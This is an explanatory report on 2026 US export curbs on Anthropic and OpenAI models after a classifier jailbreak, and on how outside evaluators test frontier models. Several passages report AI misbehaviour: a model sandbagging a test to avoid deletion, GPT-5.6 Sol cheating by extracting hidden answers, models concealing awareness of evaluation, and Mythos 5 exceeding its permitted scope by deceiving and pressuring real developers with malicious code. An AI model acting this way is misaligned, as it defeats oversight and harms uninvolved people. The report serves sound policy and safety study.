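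Late on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. The rule also applied to Anthropic's foreign-national employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers.

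| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations |

A second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but did not mention exemptions for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Fable returned the next day, while Anthropic was still negotiating over the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

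Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because officials could review a list of the organisations that wanted it. With Fable, they had to rely on classifiers to stop misuse by people they knew nothing about.

### The dispute over the evidence

The government said it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned this risk but did not explain what those services could do with them or why the danger had become urgent within three days of the launch.

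Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It added that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models for such findings, no frontier developer could release new models, since every safeguard in the industry has weaknesses of this kind.

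On 14 June more than 80 security professionals, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also pose. He said that almost nobody in the industry thought the action had a factual basis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

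The critics have the stronger argument about what Amazon's technique revealed, but officials may have worried more about how soon someone had found a bypass. Fable's safeguards were the main reason Anthropic felt able to release a model so skilled at hacking to the public, and AISI had already bypassed them within hours for single harmful questions. A minor jailbreak in the first few days is some evidence that a serious one exists, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic had predicted at launch that people would find minor ones.

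Even so, a rule based on nationality was a poor way to address that worry. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, and a foreign spy could have used an American's account. The rule also covered Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards to bypass and was available only to partners Anthropic had vetted.

The government and Anthropic were already in conflict, which makes the directive harder to accept as a purely technical judgement. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, partly blamed Anthropic for the new scrutiny. He said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and in effect announced a cyber weapon. But officials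 also restricted OpenAI two weeks later, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department relied on export law, which the June order had not changed. Under that law, Anthropic needed a licence to let foreigners use a model, ten days after the president had declined to require a licence for releasing models.

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only the model's answers, not its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering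 a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that authority.

The government could answer that distillation blurs this distinction, because enough of Claude's answers reveal some of the technology. The Harvard essay compares this with compiled software, which the rule on foreign nationals inside the United States explicitly excludes, even though people can sometimes work out the source code from it.

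On 18 June members of the House of Representatives asked the department what its legal and factual grounds were and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department dropped the licence requirement a week later.

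A developer that expects to win in court may still choose to comply. It would lose sales during the case, and it would risk criminal penalties if it kept the model running and then lost. The government can therefore stop a release for a few weeks even on doubtful legal grounds.

### What Anthropic changed before Fable returned

Anthropic retrained the classifier to block Amazon's technique and did not change the model. Anthropic wrote that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old ones too, the case for the suspension is weaker. The retrained classifier also gave users more false positives, even though the behaviour it was retrained to block was, by Anthropic's account, routine defensive work.

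Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other tools can already do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort someone needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily others can find or obtain the technique

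Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion, because weaker public models could write the same exploit code, and probably low on the second as well. If officials and developers had agreed on such a scale before June, they would at least have known which facts to argue about. But the scale doesn't specify what score should lead to a recall, and the companies drafting it have a commercial interest in where that threshold is set.

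Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Officials would also get the models' safeguards to attack before a broad release, and Anthropic's technical staff would work alongside them. The company said it would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and keep a 24-hour watch on the main channels for reporting them.

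### Twenty approved customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launching it on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect to need government approval for each customer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Lutnick two days before the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* said Lutnick had called Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval.

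About 20 companies, which OpenAI did not name, got the first version. The limit applied to the flagship model, Sol, and to the cheaper Terra and Luna, even though Terra's general performance was similar to GPT-5.5's, which the public could already use.

Sol was close in capability to the models that had caused the alarm. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and built parts of exploits but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI rated its cyber risk below "Critical". Anthropic had voluntarily withheld a model of similar skill in April, so officials had some reason to ask OpenAI to do roughly the same for a few weeks.

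OpenAI objected mainly to how the government chose who got access. It said the process kept the best tools from developers, defenders and partners abroad, and should not become the long-term default. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, criticised the government for deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight", according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

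CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that all three models would be available to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration, but a White House official said that no such permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

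That accurately describes the June order, but not how officials behaved. Lutnick had written publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. OpenAI had also just seen a competitor lose its two strongest models for two weeks. A company in that position may well agree to a request it is legally free to refuse. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) had called the order "voluntary in form", and the events of June support that cautious wording.

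### Effects on development and testing

For two weeks, Anthropic needed a licence to let its foreign employees use Mythos 5, and the rule for Fable 5 lasted longer. Anthropic's two posts on the episode don't describe how this affected its work. A foreign engineer without a licence could not have attacked the new classifier on Fable, or compared Fable's answers with those of Mythos, when the company urgently needed both. The legal case for requiring a licence was also strongest for foreign employees who work directly with a model's weights, because access to weights is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard essay.

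The directive was intended to limit the damage from a jailbreak, but its wording would also have applied to foreign testers, so it could have shut out people who were looking for more serious jailbreaks. One of these testers, AISI, was still working on a method for longer attacks when Fable launched.

Developers now had to plan their launches around the government. Mint's *US grows anxious over AI, orders Sam Altman to delay GPT 5.6*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in June companies were unsure which officials to brief, what to show them and how early. OpenAI's staff worried that the action against Anthropic could disrupt their own future launches. The length of a review matters because developers release new models so quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 56 days later. A 30-day review takes up more than half of that interval,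 and the 90 days in the May draft would have exceeded it.

The review may delay release by less than 30 days, because the developer can run its own tests at the same time. But officials need a nearly finished model, since their results may no longer apply if the developer later retrains it or changes its classifiers. This gives developers a reason to finish safeguards earlier, but also to avoid late improvements that might restart the discussion with officials.

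The Fable case may also affect how willing people are to report jailbreaks. Amazon's researchers found a weakness, as developers ask outside testers to do, and their finding led to a worldwide shutdown. Another company might now tell only the developer, or wait until it is sure that the finding is serious. To encourage reports, Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Such a programme gives the developer a chance to fix a fault quickly, but it makes officials depend more on the developer to tell them about it.

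Customers abroad learned that the US government could cut off their access to a model within hours by sending a letter. They had no notice, and the letter contained no accusation against them. When Mythos 5 returned, it went only to US organisations. A European hospital or bank that relies on such a model for security could lose access during an attack. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and the British government did not respond.

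### A framework that stayed secret

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline, but it would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials discussed it on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Only participating companies would learn the details. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

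Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country "can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Officials have a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since publishing them would help developers train for them and might teach attackers something. But without revealing any test questions, officials could publish how they choose trusted partners, how long a review takes and how a company can contest a decision.

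The secrecy makes it hard to tell how much the government influenced later releases. Google said in July that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to business users it had approved for its Daybreak programme, and planned a version with more cyber safeguards for paying ChatGPT customers. OpenAI rated Astra more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol, believing it had reached the "Critical" level. Yet the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* describes a release shaped by OpenAI's own decisions, including a pause in some internal work in August, and mentions no government-approved customer list. Officials may have reviewed Astra under the framework without announcing it. Government influence was easier to see in the most restricted tier, where Anthropic was still working with officials in September to admit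 Mythos users outside the United States.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with Trump. They agreed to control their models' risks internally, have a separate team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and let an independent committee of the board oversee the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. It left the companies to decide whether to hold back a model. At about the same time, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety requirements, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*.

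### Who would hold the power to block a release

In its June statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals of this kind, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

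Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so a slow regulator could delay a release by not reaching a decision. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see problems well before a launch. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers might find it harder to predict what would get a release blocked.

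Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed that the government should be able to act earlier, by blocking risky training, and that the law should require risk assessments and outside testing. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. A bill that Anthropic had circulated privately in October gave the government much less power. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that officials could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

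Under that standard, the Commerce Department could hardly have used Amazon's report to justify stopping Fable 5. Requiring approval before release might not have prevented the dispute. If Reuters' source is right, officials had approved Fable 5 before launch and changed their minds within three days. A law would also need to specify what evidence justifies withdrawing a model that people already use, and how quickly the developer can challenge the decision.

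## Outside evaluators: what they may test, for how long, and what they may publish

Developers do much of the testing for whether their models are dangerous themselves, but they also let outsiders test them, often before release. These outside evaluators form a separate access tier, which includes government bodies such as AISI and CAISI, research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and companies such as Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills. Evaluators sometimes get a model with fewer safeguards than most customers do, but the developer usually decides how long they have it, which internal records they see and how much they may publish.

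### From queries to internal records

Much of today's debate about evaluators goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). At the time, outside auditors of the leading private models could do little more than send queries and read the answers, which is called black-box access. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors also need to examine the model's inner workings and how the company built it.

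Testing the finished product shows what users will get, but its safeguards can hide what the model is able to do. Ordinary accounts also limit the number of requests, so testers can end up with too few trials for a reliable result, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

A version with reduced safeguards lets the tester measure the model's own abilities and how much the safeguards hold back.

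Access to the model's written reasoning helps a tester interpret a failure. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test, then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Someone who saw only the score would have concluded that the model lacked the skill. The written reasoning is not fully reliable, though, because models' explanations often don't match what produced their answers.

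Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. A tester who can fine-tune a model can therefore estimate what a thief would get from stolen weights.

A tester who has the model's weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer, and use this to search for prompts that make the model fail. Some of these prompts look like gibberish, so a person would be very unlikely to think of them. The tester can also study the model's activations, for example to check whether it flatters users by adapting to their politics. A tester who can only query the model can collect examples of this flattery, but finding none is weak evidence that the model doesn't do it. It is much stronger evidence if the activations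 contain no trace of whether the user is conservative or liberal.

Evaluators can use internal records to see how a developer reached its conclusions. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research in a catastrophic way. Most of its tests of the model's autonomy had become too easy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Querying Opus 4.6 could help evaluators judge whether Anthropic was right, but it would not show them how little evidence Anthropic had. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public report in line with the updated review. For an earlier review, METR received unpublished documents and written answers from Anthropic and interviewed key employees.

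*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for any audit, arguing that it works on any system, shows how that system would behave in practice and carries less risk than deeper access. This position is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say. Querying a model is the right way to check the safeguards users will meet, but it gives much weaker support for a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, because a tester can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts.

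How much access evaluators should have depends on what the developer claims and how much harm a mistake would do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capabilities might require partial access to the model's internals and substantial information about it. They reserve full access for cases such as a step change in capabilities or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

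### The security cost of deeper access

Developers worry that evaluators will leak their models or trade secrets. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) compare these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Their matrix rates each kind of access by how much it would contribute to different threats. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access.

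| Access | High risk | Medium risk |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, including raw reasoning | Jailbreaks | Copying by distillation, harmful use, stolen logins, access that outlasts the test |
| Reading weights and activations | Theft of the model, accidental exposure | Rebuilding a similar model, jailbreaks, harmful use, stolen logins |
| Changing weights, including fine-tuning | Tampering, jailbreaks, harmful use, access that outlasts the test | Theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen logins |
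| Training data | Rebuilding a similar model, accidental exposure | Tampering, harmful use, stolen logins |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Rebuilding a similar model, jailbreaks, stolen logins |

Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on published research, reported incidents and consultations with experts. The ratings, which they call indicative, are not estimates of how likely a leak is. Google, which has an interest in how much access evaluators get, supported the project. The fear of leaks has at least one clear precedent. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

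The matrix is most useful for choosing protections. A fine-tuning test needs an isolated copy of the model, so that nobody can tamper with the version customers use. The developer can easily prevent access from outlasting a test by making every login expire automatically. Casper and colleagues describe two ways to offer deep access without handing over the weights. Auditors can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, or send their analyses to an interface that runs them on the model and returns only the results. Casper and colleagues also note that employees may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a competitor, since AI companies regularly try to hire one another's researchers.

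Evaluators often need a model with its safeguards removed, but the matrix has no separate row for one. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help carry out a cyberattack. In the summer of 2026, honest evaluators ran such models, and the models themselves attacked real systems.

### Government testers

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased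 models. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

These agreements predate the June order's review of models with strong hacking skills, and they cover national security more broadly. CAISI can draw on experts from across the government who know about threats that private testers may not know about. The announcement gave a count of evaluations but didn't list the models or the findings, so outsiders can't tell how often a test led a developer to change or delay a release.

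Britain's AISI publishes more. It studied over 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tests models for dangerous skills and also attacks their safeguards. Its testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI also tests whether models pursue the goals their developers intended, using methods that Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*.

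As a government body, AISI can criticise a model without risking its income. But it still needs the developer's cooperation to get access before release, and it often has very little time for testing.

### Days instead of weeks

Under the European code of practice, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most evaluation methods and serious risks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with the help of an AI model, collects the testing times disclosed in system cards and evaluators' reports. All the times it lists for 2025 and early 2026 are shorter than 20 business days.

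| Model | Release | Evaluator | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks by METR's account |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
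| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before release. If it kept access until launch, it had the model for about 20 business days, though its evaluation took only three weeks. Many developers disclose no testing times, so the cases in the table may not be typical of the industry.

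A short testing period is adequate if the evaluator can run an existing set of questions and compare the scores with those of earlier models. It becomes a serious problem if the model does something unexpected, because the evaluator then has to work out whether the fault lies in the model or the test, design a new experiment and run it. Evaluators also often test an unfinished version, which the developer may change before release.

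Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it decided that it would need significantly longer to develop the necessary experiments. It had received a first version on 24 January and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without Apollo's assessment. It disclosed this in the system card, which is better than publishing a hurried verdict.

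METR had more access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, yet its main measurement was inconclusive. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take human experts. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) got very different estimates depending on how it counted these attempts:

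- about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure
- about 71 hours if it left those attempts out, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success

METR had a version of Sol without safeguards and could read its raw reasoning, so deeper access to the model would not by itself have solved the cheating problem. METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, and might have built some with more time. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI.

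Limited access did prevent METR from determining whether training that reduces misbehavior makes a model more honest or better at avoiding detection. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved fairly openly. If a later model misbehaves less, METR wrote, an ordinary test before release cannot show which explanation is right, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

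This problem dates back at least to GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an assessment of that model by ARC, the organisation METR grew out of. ARC said it would need the final version of the model, and would have to fine-tune it, before it could reliably judge the risks.

OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report on Sol before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

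### METR inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, developers began to let evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher to study how it monitored AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

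Anthropic went much further on 15 October, when it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds architectural details because METR also works with other companies, but says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it.

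METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

Most of Anthropic's evaluators have weaker terms than METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels. At the lowest, organisations such as the biosecurity group SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator at the top level.

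Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is fair in one respect, since a bank and an AI company both know more about their own risks than an outsider can. But regulators send examiners whether or not the bank wants them, whereas Anthropic chose to admit METR. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Large banks have whole teams of examiners, while METR's six would struggle to read everything they can see with employee-level access.

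Krell is probably right that outside evaluators can't examine everything, but they can still choose which incident or training run to investigate, without asking Anthropic to prepare a selection. When a developer decides what evaluators should see, even an honest one can easily leave out something important, because it may not know that it matters.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined task. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length.

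Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against OpenAI. It will examine whether training encouraged such behaviour, whether strong tests provoke it, whether it has happened inside the company, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some findings.

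| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed questions about particular models, training runs and tests |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Mostly approved staff, and no access to the company's Slack messages |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture | Information it cannot share for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
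| Publication | No approval needed, with redactions in narrow categories | Independent reports, but OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed |

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that Apollo may be unable to get any other way.

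OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo just because it was unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The promise is valuable but hard to check, since an outsider who hasn't seen a document can't easily judge why the company withheld it.

Critics said the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet,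 that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

One advantage of the narrow scope is that Apollo has stated four claims in advance, so readers will be able to see which ones it confirmed and which it couldn't assess. METR has no such list for its broad role at Anthropic, so it will be harder to tell what its team never had time to examine. But a fixed scope is poorly suited to finding unexpected problems, which is the main reason to bring in an outsider.

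None of the arrangements gives evaluators both full access and full independence. METR's team at Anthropic has the deepest access and strong publication rights, but the company it is judging granted both. Goodfire will see inside OpenAI's models, but it will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. AISI is financially independent of the developers but often has only days to test a model. An outsider with an ordinary account can publish almost anything but has very little access.

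### Tests that reached real systems

Evaluators remove safeguards to find out how capable a model is. This was fairly safe while models could only write text, but once a model can use tools and act for hours on its own, a test can harm uninvolved people.

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts by seven models to attack two simulated networks. It had switched off the classifiers for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. In 10 of the attempts, models took 19 actions outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and Sol took two, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

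In the worst case, Mythos 5 mistook two software developers for part of the exercise. It created false identities, submitted malicious code to a real project and pressed the developers to accept it. They refused, and AISI found no harm from the incident. AISI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI thinks the task instructions may have contributed, because they named the networks the models could attack but did not explain what the models could do on the open internet.

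In the other incident, Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A target's invented name happened to match a real web address, so a model broke into a real website. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) reports that the break-in used a basic weakness and that Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's own data. Irregular also reported related incidents with other companies' models in the same test environment.

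Reading RUSI's paper would not have prepared evaluators for much of this. It deals mainly with people who misuse their access and with accidents such as leaks. Hurel and colleagues mention misbehaviour by the model itself but largely leave it aside. The incidents show that deep access carries a further risk, even when the evaluator is trustworthy.

Cutting all internet access would remove most of this danger but also make the tests less realistic, since real attackers look up information and download tools. AISI plans to monitor tests in real time and control network connections more precisely, which could mean, for example, letting a model reach only approved sites. OpenAI said it would review how it approves requests for internet access and for reduced safeguards. If developers respond by refusing such requests, evaluators will learn less about the models that most need testing.

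### Models that suspect a test

An evaluation is useful only if the model behaves roughly as it would in real use. Models increasingly recognise that they may be under test. According to IAPS, AISI found that Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The model disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

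Reassuring results are hard to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested, though this may not change how it acts. If Opus 4.6 behaves well in 1,000 such tests, it will have recognised about 800 of them, and a tester who relies on what the model discloses will notice only a small share of those 800.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether such suspicions affect behaviour. It uses tools that interpret a model's activations, then has another model judge whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. The judging model found that it had in 43% of audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives little detail about how the choices changed. A model that becomes more cautious under test will look safer than it is, while one that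 takes more risks because it thinks the situation is fake may look more dangerous than it is.

AISI's July incident shows that the second kind of error can cause real harm. A model that mistakes real people for part of a test is dangerous whether or not it intends harm. AISI's investigators replayed the scenario and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

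Deeper access would help evaluators with this problem. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that simple statistical tools could separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, and that the model already represented existing safety tests as artificial. An evaluator who can change the activations could try to suppress this signal and see whether the model still behaves well. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, also makes a test harder to recognise, but outside evaluators would need access to users' data. An evaluator who can only send queries for a week can't use either method.

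### Researchers without a contract

Most safety researchers don't work for an evaluator that has an agreement with a developer, but some have got early access to models through temporary programmes. In December 2024, OpenAI invited researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 to test its next frontier models. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* asked for new evaluations and for controlled demonstrations of how the models could cause serious harm. OpenAI chose the participants and said the programme did not replace its formal testing.

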